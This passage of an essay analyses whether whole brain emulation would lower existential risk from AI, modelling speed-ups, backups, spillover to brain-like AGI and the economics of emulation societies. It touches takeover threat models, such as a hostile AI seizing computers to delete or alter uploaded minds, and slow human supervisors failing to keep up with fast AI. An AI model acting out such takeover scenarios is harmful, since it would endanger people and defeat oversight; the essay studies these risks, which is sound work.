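Uploading might still make AI safer by letting people keep up with it. A controller can hold a system steady if it responds quickly compared with the changes it has to correct, a principle Sandberg illustrates with the governor of a steam engine and the steering of a boat. A controller that responds too slowly overcorrects or loses track of the system. As computers get faster and people don't, a "cybernetic gap" opens between them.

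Suppose an AI works at 1,000 times human speed, and a supervisor needs an hour of thought to review its work. If the supervisor is biological, the AI has 1,000 hours of its own time, or about six weeks, before the review is finished. A supervisor at s = 100 cuts this to ten hours, and one at s = 1,000 cuts it to one. Better supervision would lower a in the model, so it could reduce the risk even if AI progress speeds up as much as the researchers do.

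But uploading the supervisors only closes the gap in speed. An AI that was much better than people at deception or at writing software would still be better if they ran at the same speed. If the AI then speeds up by the same factor as the supervisors did, the original gap in speed returns.

Speed could change a in other ways too. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, but only five between Islamabad and Delhi, so leaders there would have almost no time to find out whether a launch was an accident. For leaders at s = 1,000, five minutes would last about three and a half days, long enough to argue, call the other side and sleep on the decision. The extra time would be of limited help, because new information would still arrive at physical speed, and they might have no new radar data for much of that time.

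Physical enforcement would get harder. Sandberg compares fast societies to empires, which fall apart if a rebellious province can entrench itself before the army arrives from the capital. If troops or police take a calendar day to reach a city running at s = 1,000, the rebels have 2.7 subjective years to prepare. The model holds the parameter *a* constant at all speeds, but nobody knows whether *a* would rise or fall as speed increased.

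### The people who stay biological

The risk per subjective year applies to people who upload. Biological people live one subjective year per calendar year, so the right-hand column of the table applies to them. At s = 1,000, uploads face a 0.10% risk of catastrophe for each year they experience, while biological people face a risk of about 64% per calendar year. Nearly all of that 64% comes from the activity of the fast society.

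The model so far assumes that everyone counted in a is fast. Now let a share p of the population upload, and assume that the danger people create is proportional to the number of subjective years they live. The hazard per calendar year becomes

n + c + a(1 − p + p·s)

If only 1% of people upload, at s = 1,000, the hazard per calendar year is 0.021, nearly double what it was before. The biological majority faces this full hazard in each year they live. The uploads live 1,000 subjective years in the same time, so their risk is about 0.002% per subjective year. If 90% upload, the hazard rises to 0.91 per calendar year, which means a 60% chance of catastrophe within the year, and the uploads' risk rises to 0.09% per subjective year.

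Uploading more people puts the remaining biological people at greater risk, but there are fewer of them. Proposal (c) therefore has to involve most people. If few upload, a small group gets a large reduction in risk while everyone else's risk rises. As more people upload, each remaining person also has a stronger reason to do so, whether or not they want to. Copying would strengthen the effect, because a larger population of emulations would do more dangerous things per calendar year.

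A speed limit would help. If all but a handful of people uploaded at s = 5, those few would face a hazard of 1.5% per calendar year instead of 1.1%, and the uploads would still get most of the possible benefit. Sandberg thinks governments can limit speed in particular areas, as when stock exchanges impose delays to stop high-frequency trading. Enforcing a limit on minds would be harder, since anyone who broke it would gain an advantage.

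The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument about conflict in a 2016 Econlib post about Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. The book describes an economy of emulations, or "ems", who live years in a calendar day. Caplan argued that a small risk of conflict between ems and humans in each em generation adds up to a very high risk in each human generation. For example, if a generation lasts 30 subjective years, one human generation at s = 1,000 contains 1,000 em generations. A 0.1% chance of conflict in each gives a 63% chance overall.

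Caplan also expected the risk per generation to grow. Within a few of their own generations, the ems would have a separate identity and their own social networks. In Hanson's scenario they would vastly outnumber the humans, who would own most of the wealth but contribute nothing to the economy. Caplan thought these were conditions for "ugly – and plausibly genocidal – group conflict". The separation is more plausible because, as Sandberg notes, the difficulty of talking with slow minds gives fast minds a reason to talk mostly to one another.

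Caplan's argument applies only if ems are psychologically like humans. He expected employers to emulate unusually robot-like people, in which case he thought biological humans would stay in charge. But the safety case also depends on ems keeping human motives, and those could include resentment of a rich minority that doesn't work.

This calculation is weakened by its assumption that the risk in each generation is independent of what happened in earlier ones. Five hundred peaceful generations might leave behind laws and habits that make conflict much less likely in the next five hundred. Emulations also don't have to die, so one who had biological children might still be around to care about them. Most of the danger may come early, while emulations and biological humans are still working out how to live together.

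Bostrom and Shulman (2023) make a related argument about wars, revolutions and seizures of property in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. If these kept happening at their historical intervals but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal human lifespan. With one upheaval per subjective century, for instance, someone who lived 80 years alongside a society at s = 1,000 would face 800. They conclude that human security would require "ultra-stable peace" and lasting economic protections.

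The required stability can be roughly estimated from the model. If people live 1,000 subjective years per calendar year (s = 1,000), keeping the danger from human activity at 0.1% per calendar year would require a, the risk per subjective year, to fall to one in a million. People would have to become about as unlikely to destroy themselves as asteroids and volcanoes are to destroy them. No human society has shown that it can do this, though none has been able to save copies of its leaders and test them either.

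The death of every biological human would be an appalling crime, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the uploads failed to carry on what matters about humanity, which depends partly on whether they would be conscious. Someone who thinks the uploads would carry it on might accept a higher risk per calendar year from conflict of this kind than from an AI that killed everyone, though biological people might reasonably disagree.

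### Pandemics, power cuts and backups

Uploading would also change which events could kill people. A biological virus can't infect an emulation, and a volcanic winter that ruined harvests would be less dangerous to minds that need electricity instead of food. Natural disasters make up very little of the total risk, so the main benefit would be protection from engineered pandemics, which are part of a. If engineered pandemics made up half of a, uploading everyone would cut a from 0.001 to 0.0005. At s = 1,000, that would reduce the risk more than any further increase in speed could. The protection would be incomplete until robots could maintain the computers, because a pandemic could still kill the technicians.

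In exchange, emulations would depend completely on power, hardware and software. A power cut would not necessarily kill anyone whose files survived. But if everyone were an emulation and the power failed everywhere, there might be nobody running who could restore it.

Power cuts and solar storms would be no more frequent in calendar time, so a fast society would face fewer of them per subjective year. Repairs would still take as long in calendar time, however, and a three-day repair would last about eight subjective years for anyone still running at s = 1,000. Sandberg points out that internal software bugs appear quickly in fast systems, but bugs that depend on people or the environment can take a long time to appear however fast the system runs. At s = 1,000, a fault that shows up only in a once-in-50-years solar storm could go unnoticed for 50,000 subjective years.

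Backups protect uploaded people well only if the copies fail independently. Suppose there are three copies of everyone's files, each with a 1% chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. But if all three use the same software, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that a flaw in it corrupts every copy, the chance of losing everything is at least 0.5%, or 5,000 times higher. Adding a fourth copy on the same software would do almost nothing to reduce that risk.

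Location matters for the same reason. Hanson expected emulations to live in a few giant cities, and Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion piece about his book, points out that a few big bombs could then destroy the entire population. Running fast encourages emulations to crowd together, because signals to distant minds take longer in subjective time. Remote backups would help, but a person running at s = 1,000 with a daily backup could lose up to 2.7 subjective years of their life when restored.

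Backups would also do little against an opponent who wanted to destroy or control them. A hostile AI that took over the computers could delete the files, alter them or keep them from being run. Bostrom and Shulman warn that even an ordinary security breach could mean mass murder in a mostly digital population. Backups therefore protect better against accidents and local wars than against hostile AI, the danger that motivated the proposal.

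### Why living faster doesn't reduce a step risk

Treating AI as a steady hazard of 1% a year makes uploading look better than it should. Suppose instead that each calendar year there is a 10% chance that somebody builds the first vastly superhuman AI, and a 10% chance that building it ends in catastrophe. Until it is built, the hazard is still 1% per calendar year, the same as c. The average wait is ten calendar years, or 10,000 subjective years at s = 1,000, so the risk per subjective year is only 0.001%. But the chance that building the AI ends in catastrophe is still 10%.

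The extra years before the step would be worth having, and people could also use them to prepare. Sandberg distinguishes state risks, which fall if humanity spends less time in the dangerous state, from transition risks (his term for step risks), which fall if it has more time to prepare. But for this to help, preparation has to speed up more than the approach of the step does. If building the AI takes ten subjective years of work and nothing else, developers at s = 1,000 finish in less than four days, and everyone has had the same amount of subjective time to prepare as before.

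Extra time may also help less with a one-time step than with a recurring danger. Sandberg suggests that slowing down helps most with problems people solve by learning from experience, and less with those that require foresight. People have little experience to learn from before a one-time step, except from smaller experiments.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner express the same idea mathematically by making the hazard proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). When ζ = 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk, as in a model by the economist Charles Jones that resembles Russian roulette. Pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the chance of surviving a given number of pulls, though stopping early does. When ζ is less than 1, going faster lowers the total risk, because running several experiments at once is less dangerous than running them in turn. When ζ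 is greater than 1, going faster raises the total risk. They find that a good policy response can widen the range in which speed helps, but the overall effect remains ambiguous.

Nobody knows which value of ζ would fit AI development. A value above 1 seems plausible if rival teams give each other reasons to cut corners. A value below 1 would be plausible if the same safety work protected against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same no matter how many laboratories work on pathogens. Uploading most people wouldn't settle which value is right, and it would add a step risk of its own.

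### Which measure of risk to use

In the model, the best speed depends on whether risk is measured per calendar year or per subjective year. At s = 1, the average time until catastrophe is 91 years. At s = 5, it is 67 calendar years, in which people live 333 subjective years. At s = 1,000, it is about one calendar year, in which they live 990 subjective years. The highest speed therefore lets people experience the most life before a catastrophe, but the lowest gives humanity the best chance of existing next century.

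A serious argument supports counting in subjective years. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same amount of experience. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a thesis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that wellbeing should depend on experienced duration too. An hour-long headache is worse than a five-minute one because there is more of it, and a mind running twelve times faster would experience an hour of headache in five minutes of clock time. The thesis concedes that this intuition is hard to justify by looking for the value in each separate moment. It also responds to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's preprint "Welfare and Felt Duration", which argues that the speed of thought is a poor basis for measuring wellbeing.

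Even if subjective time is the right way to measure wellbeing, it doesn't follow that people should minimise the risk per subjective year. Much of the concern about existential risk is for the very long future that a catastrophe would prevent. What matters for that future is cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

The philosopher David Thorstad is wary of cumulative risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, relates it to the risk in each period by a standard formula. If the risk per period is r_P, the cumulative risk over N periods is

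r_C = 1 − (1 − r_P)^N

Thorstad criticises Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be enormously valuable. To have even that small a chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, so the reduction Bostrom describes would require a huge cut in the risk per century. Thorstad prefers to discuss the risk in each period, partly because people alive now can do something about the risk in their own century but very little about the risk a million centuries away.

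His point about control is reasonable, but uploading makes the risk per period easier to misread. In the model at s = 1,000, the risk per subjective century is about 10%, which is lower than most estimates for the present. But one calendar century contains 1,000 subjective centuries, so the chance of surviving it is practically zero, compared with about 33% at s = 1. Anyone quoting a risk per period for a society of emulations would have to specify the kind of period and how many there will be.

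The number of subjective years at risk depends on what ends the danger. Suppose the world becomes safe after people do 100 subjective years of work, perhaps because they have solved AI alignment and set up institutions to enforce the solution. If c stays constant per calendar year, the total risk over that period is 67% at s = 1, 26% at s = 5 and 10% at s = 1,000. In this case, risk per subjective year is the right guide, and uploading looks very good. If c rises in proportion to s, the total risk is 67% at every speed.

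Now suppose safety depends on something slow, such as building physical defences or waiting for hostile governments to change, and takes 100 calendar years. The total risk is then 67% at s = 1, 78% at s = 5, and almost 100% at s = 1,000. If the danger never ends, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, and uploading affects only how much people experience before it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out the first of these cases in a more general form. They assume that the hazard depends on the level of technology, A. The total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

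X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard per year at technology level A, Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, and the chance of long-term survival is e^(−X). Faster progress raises Ȧ and lowers X, as long as X is finite, which requires the hazard to eventually fall towards zero quickly enough. Even if progress raises the risk in the short term, humanity gets through the dangerous levels sooner. They give the example of a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924, which might lower the yearly hazard but would mean living through the nuclear standoffs again.

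A population of fast uploaded researchers would greatly accelerate technology, but uploading would also speed up people's dangerous activities. If both δ and Ȧ rise by a factor of s, the factor cancels and X stays the same. Uploading therefore lowers X only for dangers that accumulate with calendar time at a given level of technology, so the result again depends on how much of the hazard is in c.

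The result also assumes that everything relevant to risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures keep improving at their old rate, and the chance of long-term survival drops from above zero to zero. Uploading only the researchers could have this effect, because they would invent things far faster than biological courts and legislatures could respond. Uploading most people would speed up the institutions too, which is one of the better arguments for proposal (c) over a partial version. But it wouldn't speed up physical safety work, such as building shelters or running medical trials on people who stayed biological.

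Trammell and Aschenbrenner are also optimistic about growth because richer societies give up more consumption for safety. In their model, the hazard rises while people are poor, then falls as they become rich enough to care more about surviving than about consuming more. Their simulation gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology adds about 0.7 percentage points. They assume governments choose the best policy and warn that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit. Even with good government, most emulations might never become rich enough to make that trade. Hanson expected competition between copies to push most emulations' wages down to subsistence, and workers earning that little would have little to spare for safety, however much their economy produced.

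## Arguments that emulation research would raise the risk from AI

Working on emulation could be a mistake even if a world with emulations would be safer than one without them. The research would have effects long before anyone was emulated, and many projects would probably never get that far. One worry is that other people would use the discoveries to build a different kind of AI. Another is that emulations would only postpone de novo AI, so humanity would go through two dangerous transitions.

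Early on, researchers at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute mostly agreed that emulations would be a safer first step than de novo AI, but were much less sure that anyone should speed up work on them. They worried that scans and neuroscience might make powerful AI possible well before an emulation, as Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had suggested. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, writes that people concerned about AI risk have traditionally considered developing emulation first "desirable but unrealistic", and cites a report from the 2011 Singularity Summit.

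### How partial success could lead to brain-like AI

Benjamin Hilton's 2022 profile for 80,000 Hours gives a version of the spillover argument adapted from Bostrom. If scanning and computing power are the main obstacles, researchers might be able to emulate a brain without understanding it. But they could easily learn how brains work from the data they gathered, and somebody could use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI. Bostrom and Eth both considered neuromorphic AI less safe than other kinds.

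The most detailed version is *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, apparently by the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He uses the term "partial brain emulation" for anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful. It doesn't have to speak or think. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, and he also includes the tools for making one. His argument is roughly this:

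1. An emulation needs many separate pieces, including the wiring, a model of how each type of neuron responds, and the update rules.
2. Some pieces are much easier to get than others, so researchers will have some of them for years before they have the rest.
3. An emulation of a person needs nearly all the pieces. An AI developer needs only the ones that make a system more capable, and can fill the gaps with artificial parts and training.
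4. So the AI developer will probably finish first.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. That step is plausible partly because a developer can easily test whether a change makes a system more useful, but would struggle to test whether it makes the system more like a decent human being.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving nearly all of the problems would be very good, but that solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. The percentages are figurative, since nobody can measure them. He admits that research could in principle avoid the bad range, for example if a team spent decades building a scanner that produced no data until it was finished, then got everything at once. He thinks this is very unlikely, because brain research tends to produce expensive, noisy, partial results that slowly improve.

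The brain's update rules are probably the most dangerous thing emulation research could reveal to AI developers. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, so someone who worked out how a small patch learns might be able to run a similar algorithm on a computer, at any size, without copying anybody's memories. Wiring diagrams could also suggest how to arrange the parts of an artificial network.

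Recordings of brain activity could help AI developers even if nobody understood them. In a LessWrong discussion about modifying uploads, a commenter proposed "brain imitation learning", in which developers would train a network to reproduce recorded brain activity, much as they first train a language model to reproduce text. Brain activity reflects both what people know and how they process it, so the network might learn much of both before its ordinary training began. The commenter challenged doubters to explain what researchers would do with such expensive data during the decades between scanning an insect and scanning a person.

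The commenter's evidence came mainly from vision, where artificial networks and brains show somewhat similar patterns of activity. Language models have also improved a great deal since then by training on text alone, so it is less clear how much brain recordings would add.

Even the animal tests that a careful project would do first could add to the risk. One commenter on the net-harm essay argued that an emulated mouse would never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was worried instead that someone else could take the model of the mouse's cortex, make it many times larger, and train it. Nobody knows whether an enlarged mouse cortex could do anything useful, but the same project would later have to test its methods on primates, and an enlarged chimpanzee cortex is harder to dismiss as a risk.

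Benson-Tilsen points to the company Flourish, which he says has $500 million in funding and employs a neuroscientist who wants to collect brain data "to support the discovery of the core algorithm". Better scanning methods would help such a company even if the methods' inventors disapproved.

### Whether a project could prevent spillover

A large, well-funded project could try to keep its work secret until the first emulation was running. Benson-Tilsen doubts this would work. The project would take many years, and people who left would take their knowledge with them. The mere news that a method worked would also encourage others to look for it.

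At the 2019 Carboncopies workshop, Koene raised the possibility that emulation research would reveal the insight behind a dangerous AI takeoff. He and Sandberg concluded that the research wouldn't necessarily help AI very much, because emulation depends more on reproducing the low-level behaviour of neurons than on understanding the algorithms they carry out.

Byrnes thinks emulation without understanding is impractical. He points out that the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating each transistor in the original hardware. A brain is far more complicated, so modellers would have to leave out most of the detail, and they would need to understand the brain to know what to leave out.

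Modellers could simplify an emulation by trial and error, removing details that didn't affect the emulated animal's behaviour, without ever learning why the simplified version worked. They would still end up with a compact working model of brain tissue, which is what an AI developer would want.

A project could also leave out the update rules and emulate only the fast electrical activity. Benson-Tilsen thinks such an emulation might be accurate for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes, which would make it about as useful as a language model. It would reveal less of the dangerous knowledge, but it would be a poor alignment researcher.

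Using machine learning to make up for missing brain data creates a different problem. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure relates to its function, and using the results to infer function in larger brains that nobody can record in full. Benson-Tilsen objects that the more a project relies on training to fill gaps, the less reason there is to expect the emulation to have human motives. The trained parts might make it work without making it human. It could behave like the original person for half a minute, then slowly drift as its artificial learning rules took effect.

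How serious this is depends on what the training does. Researchers have shown that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength, so estimating strength from size is close to measuring it. Adjusting a whole model until it behaves sensibly is much riskier, because many inhuman models would pass the same test. Benson-Tilsen says he may be reading too much into the report's remarks about this second method.

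### Whether brain maps would help safety more than capabilities

Byrnes makes the best case for an exception. In his view, the cortex and a few other regions, such as the cerebellum, run large-scale learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives, including those behind human social instincts. He wants researchers to understand the drives first and the learning algorithms much later. If they understood the learning algorithms first, developers who wanted to build compassionate brain-like AGI could build the AGI without knowing how to make it compassionate. He thinks neuroscience is moving in this order, because nearly all the researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions.

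Byrnes argues that connectomes would help correct this. A map of the cortex mostly shows the results of an animal's learning, much as the parameters of a trained network do, and reveals little about how the learning happened. Scientists have also studied the cortex so heavily that a bigger map might add little. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain a great many specialised circuits. In his exchange with Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes estimated that there are a few thousand relevant groups of neurons and that researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate the work would take centuries. A connectome would help researchers choose which groups to study, though it wouldn't explain what the groups do.

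Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality, and that mapping those structures might suggest how to design better reward functions for AI. Their support isn't entirely independent, since Marblestone commented on a draft of Byrnes's post.

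Nobody has yet carried out this research proposal by taking a social instinct from a brain map and giving it to an AI. A map of a whole human brain would also include the cortex, and Benson-Tilsen thinks the human cortex might differ enough from the mouse's to give AI developers new ideas, though he isn't sure.

Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen agree on more than the titles of their posts suggest. Byrnes accepts that an organisation trying to create true human emulations would probably do harm, and defends only certain parts of the research. His argument doesn't imply that publishing the update rules would be safe. They still disagree, mostly about how much delay to give up for progress on alignment, and Benson-Tilsen would give up very little. He thinks that funders have repeatedly failed to distinguish safe projects from harmful ones, and that alignment research which avoids the core of how intelligence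 works probably won't succeed. Byrnes agrees that the funders' record calls for scepticism, but thinks people still have to assess each proposal on its merits.

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to come before emulation, because anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it can already build brain-like AGI. If he is right, another benefit of having complete human connectomes by then is that emulation might follow soon after. It could still take years longer if memories depended on chemical details that the scans had missed, or if brain algorithms ran best on chips in a form incompatible with the stored memories.

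### How much sooner AGI might arrive

Spillover matters less if AI developers don't need neuroscience. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes gives reasons for thinking that brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI. But most recent progress in AI has come from other approaches, and one commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay thought AI companies were having "zero problems" improving their systems without emulation research.

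Benson-Tilsen replied that this also undermines the case for emulation. An emulation could change the outcome only if it could do something important that existing AI couldn't, so a successful project would have worked out how to put that missing ability into a computer, probably some time before it finished. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants emulations for their intelligence. It is weaker against proposal (b), in which a small team of emulations does safety work, because part of the team's appeal is that people could trust it. An emulation no cleverer than existing AI might still be valuable for that reason.

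The 2026 memo attempts to put a number on spillover. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the project's share of one year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Project's share of relevant spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
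| Days by which AGI comes sooner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The first row relies mainly on history. The memo lists major innovations in deep learning and gives neuroscience a strong role in only two: the neural network itself and the convolutional network, a design used mostly for images. It gives neuroscience no meaningful role in backpropagation, the standard method of training networks, or in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The memo also compares the $100–200 billion spent each year on AI research with the $2–4 billion spent on the relevant neuroscience. If neuroscience were contributing far more to AI progress than its share of the money, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding it.

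These figures are rough. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendix that contains them. The second row of the table assumes that relevant neuroscience costs $1–2 billion a year, and using the higher range from the budget comparison would roughly halve the central estimate.

A bigger problem is that the past may not be a good guide to how much AI will take from neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen agrees that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but he thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't yet got far enough to offer many. The memo also treats a dollar spent on emulation like a dollar spent on any other relevant neuroscience, whereas he objects that emulation projects deliberately look for the most dangerous knowledge.

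An average can also hide a small chance of a large effect. The memo's high estimate allows for a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight and brings AGI forward by five years. If relevant spending is $1 billion a year, the project's $100 million is 1% of a decade's total, which gives it about a 0.2% chance of being responsible for that insight. Multiplying 0.2% by five years gives the four days in the table. Since the project wouldn't actually cause a loss of exactly four days, a funder should probably consider the 0.2% chance of losing five years instead.

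The two views are fairly easy to reconcile. A $100 million project probably wouldn't get close to a human emulation, so it might do little harm or good. Benson-Tilsen's argument applies most strongly to a project large enough to have a real chance of success.

### The cost of a second transition

Suppose that nothing spilled over and emulations did come first. Bostrom's objection about two transitions would remain. With r for the AI risk without emulations, e for the risk from their arrival and q for the AI risk once they exist, the earlier condition for emulation first to be safer becomes:

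q < (r − e)/(1 − e)

If r is 20% and e is 5%, the total risk stays at 20% when q is about 15.8% and falls only if q is lower. To reduce the total risk to 15%, q would have to be about 10.5%, so emulations would need to cut the risk from AI almost in half. If e were 10%, the same reduction would require q to be about 5.6%, less than a third of the original risk.

The value of e is therefore very important, and hurrying could raise it. Institutions to regulate emulations might need decades of political groundwork, and faster research would leave less time for it. 80,000 Hours also warns that people who never age could lock in their values for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian government.

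Supporters may also overestimate how far q would fall. A commenter on Byrnes's post worried that the first AGIs, even if they were aligned, might build misaligned successors before anyone had effective security measures against this. Even emulations with good motives could make the same mistake, and a single careless group of them could build something dangerous.

### Weighing a research project

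A research project can only change the odds of each outcome. Suppose a project makes emulation 1 percentage point more likely to arrive first, and emulation arriving first would reduce existential risk by 5 points, as in the example above. The expected benefit is 1% of 5 points, or 0.05 points. Spillover from the project would cancel that benefit if it added 0.05 points of risk.

Spillover could add that much by making AGI arrive sooner. If each year of lost preparation adds 1 point of risk, a figure used only for illustration, AGI would have to arrive about 18 days sooner to cancel the benefit. That would take over $2 billion of spending on emulation at the memo's central rate, or about $500 million at its high rate. On these numbers, a project that raised the chance of emulation arriving first by a whole point for $100 million would be worthwhile, but the memo's author doesn't believe that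 any project could do this.

Spillover could also change which kind of AI comes first. If neuromorphic AI is 10 points riskier than de novo AI, a half-point rise in the chance that it comes first would cancel the benefit of a 1-point rise for emulation. To reduce risk overall, the project would have to raise emulation's chance of coming first by more than twice as much as neuromorphic AI's. Benson-Tilsen expects it to raise neuromorphic AI's chance by much more, because partial success is much easier than complete success. If neuromorphic AI's chance rose by 5 points and emulation's by 1, the added risk would be 0.5 points, ten times the benefit.

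Both of these changes would be small if de novo AI were about to arrive, because neither alternative would have time to come first. They would be much larger if governments halted AI development for a long time, which is also when emulations might matter, according to the memo. Benson-Tilsen argues that a halt would be hard to maintain in any case, because small groups could keep discovering new algorithms without much computing power. An emulation project permitted during the halt would be one more place to discover them, and its staff could do so while sincerely believing they were working on safety.

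## Models of how a society of emulations would compete, govern and secure itself

The effect of emulations on the risk from AI depends partly on the kind of society they would form. Fierce competition among them could raise both e, the risk from their arrival, and q, the risk from any AI built afterwards, while good coordination could lower both. Nobody has observed such a society, so researchers have applied economics, evolutionary reasoning and computer security to minds that anyone with the file could copy.

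### Why cheap copying would drive down wages

In a 1994 essay, Hanson assumes that emulation works, that human-level AI is out of reach, and that nobody stops people from copying themselves. His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more lawyers like her. Somebody offers to lend the money for a copy, which would have to repay the cost of its hardware. She agrees if the copy could make the repayments and still have a life worth living. She reasons the same way about each further copy, so she keeps copying herself until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest income she would accept. Most uploads might refuse to live on so little, but a few willing lawyers could fill the whole profession with their copies.

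In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) roughly estimates that once employers can choose among copies of about 1,000 people, with about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. The cost of running an emulation, or "em", is roughly proportional to its speed, so a fast em costs about as much per subjective hour as a slow one. Hanson expects the typical em to run at about 1,000 times human speed.

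Hanson also expects the economy to double every few weeks. If it doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. He attributes this growth mainly to how quickly workers could be made, rather than to how fast ems think. Today's factories can make machines much faster than people can raise and train workers. In an em economy, factories would make the workers' hardware too, so labour could grow as fast as everything else. He bases the doubling time on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods, and on the historical trend in growth rates.

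He infers from the same historical trend that the whole em era might last only a year or two. That would be 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years for a typical em, but biological people would have very little time to prepare for whatever came next. By these figures, proposal (a) would delay AI for a long time only as the emulations experience it.

The trend is weak evidence, since it rests on three earlier eras: foraging, farming and industry. The book also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Its wage prediction is more convincing than its dates, because it requires only that copying is cheap, that a few people are willing to be copied and that nobody can stop them.

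### Whether competition would favour unsafe AI

Low wages would have mixed effects on the incentive to build de novo AI. Hanson points out that employers with cheap labour would use more of it and fewer computer aids. An AI that needed as much hardware as an em would therefore save them relatively little. But an AI that did the same job on a tenth of the hardware would undercut even ems working for bare subsistence.

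An em who lost a job this way might be unable to pay for the computer it ran on, so ems as a group would have a stronger reason than biological workers to oppose de novo AI. But each firm would gain by adopting it before its rivals, and a firm with thin profits could not easily afford to wait for safety tests.

Shulman's 2010 paper describes a similar problem with changes to emulations. If a small gain in productivity lets a group expand enormously, and falling behind leaves it unable to pay for its hardware, competition could force every group to adopt changes that risk insanity or altered values. Shulman doesn't apply this to de novo AI, but the same pressure would act on a firm deciding whether to use an AI it didn't fully trust.

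Groups with a small growth advantage could quickly become the majority in a society of emulations. Suppose that 1% of emulations belong to groups that accept a dangerous shortcut, which makes their numbers grow 10% more per week than everyone else's. These groups would make up just over half the population after 50 weeks and about 99% after 100 weeks. In this invented example, careful emulations could lose control within two years without anybody changing their mind.

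Hanson expects selection to favour lineages of emulations that seek the best long-term return on their investments. A lineage that kept taking foolish gambles would go bankrupt, but selection only works against a gamble if competitors survive to replace the gambler. An AI that killed everyone would leave no cautious competitors, so competition alone gives emulations no reason to avoid existential risk.

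### Groups of copies that act as one

Instead of competing as individuals, copies might cooperate unusually well. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He assumes, as Hanson does, that emulations can do almost any job and are cheap to copy, and asks which emulations would win in an unregulated market.

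Shulman argues that an employer could avoid fatigue by saving an emulation at its most alert, starting a copy of that state for each short task, and deleting the copy when the task was finished. He thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold. Self-concerned emulations would try to escape deletion, but members of a superorganism would accept it. They would also allow experiments in which thousands or millions of copies were trained in different ways and only the best were kept. Since wages would already be close to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid ordinary emulations for the computers they needed to live.

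People might accept deletion if they regard it as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening, because a copy saved the night before would carry on. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. But that case has only one survivor, so the survey is weaker evidence about whether people would die for a copy that had already started living a separate life. Loyalty like a soldier's might also lead people to accept deletion, even if they hold no unusual view of identity.

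The productivity argument applies mainly to short jobs that don't require much learning. Hanson predicts that ems would do most of their work through short-lived copies, which he calls spurs. But he puts the saving at a factor of two or three and notes that spurs lose the chance to learn from their tasks. Superorganisms might therefore dominate routine work and policing before they dominated science.

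For AI safety, their most useful ability might be enforcing agreements. Suppose two governments want to ban some dangerous technology but don't trust each other to keep the ban. Shulman proposes inspection teams made up of copies loyal to each side:

1. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering.
2. The members examine the same information, and each can independently alert the world to a violation.
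3. They can send only short, public messages, so they can't smuggle out secrets.
4. The program regularly returns them to their saved states, so they forget what they have seen and their loyalties don't drift.

This addresses the problem in arms control that inspectors can also be spies. The same method could in principle check whether a laboratory was building a forbidden AI, but only if the inspectors had access to all the relevant computers. Repeatedly restoring the inspectors also creates a weakness, because an opponent who stole one inspector's file could rehearse a deception until it worked, then use it on that inspector every time.

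Superorganisms could also make war more likely. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism might see the loss as a temporary shortage of hardware and use the spoils to restore its population, in which case deterrence would work poorly. A superorganism wouldn't necessarily be as reckless with AI, because an AI that destroyed the last copy would also end whatever cause the members were willing to die for.

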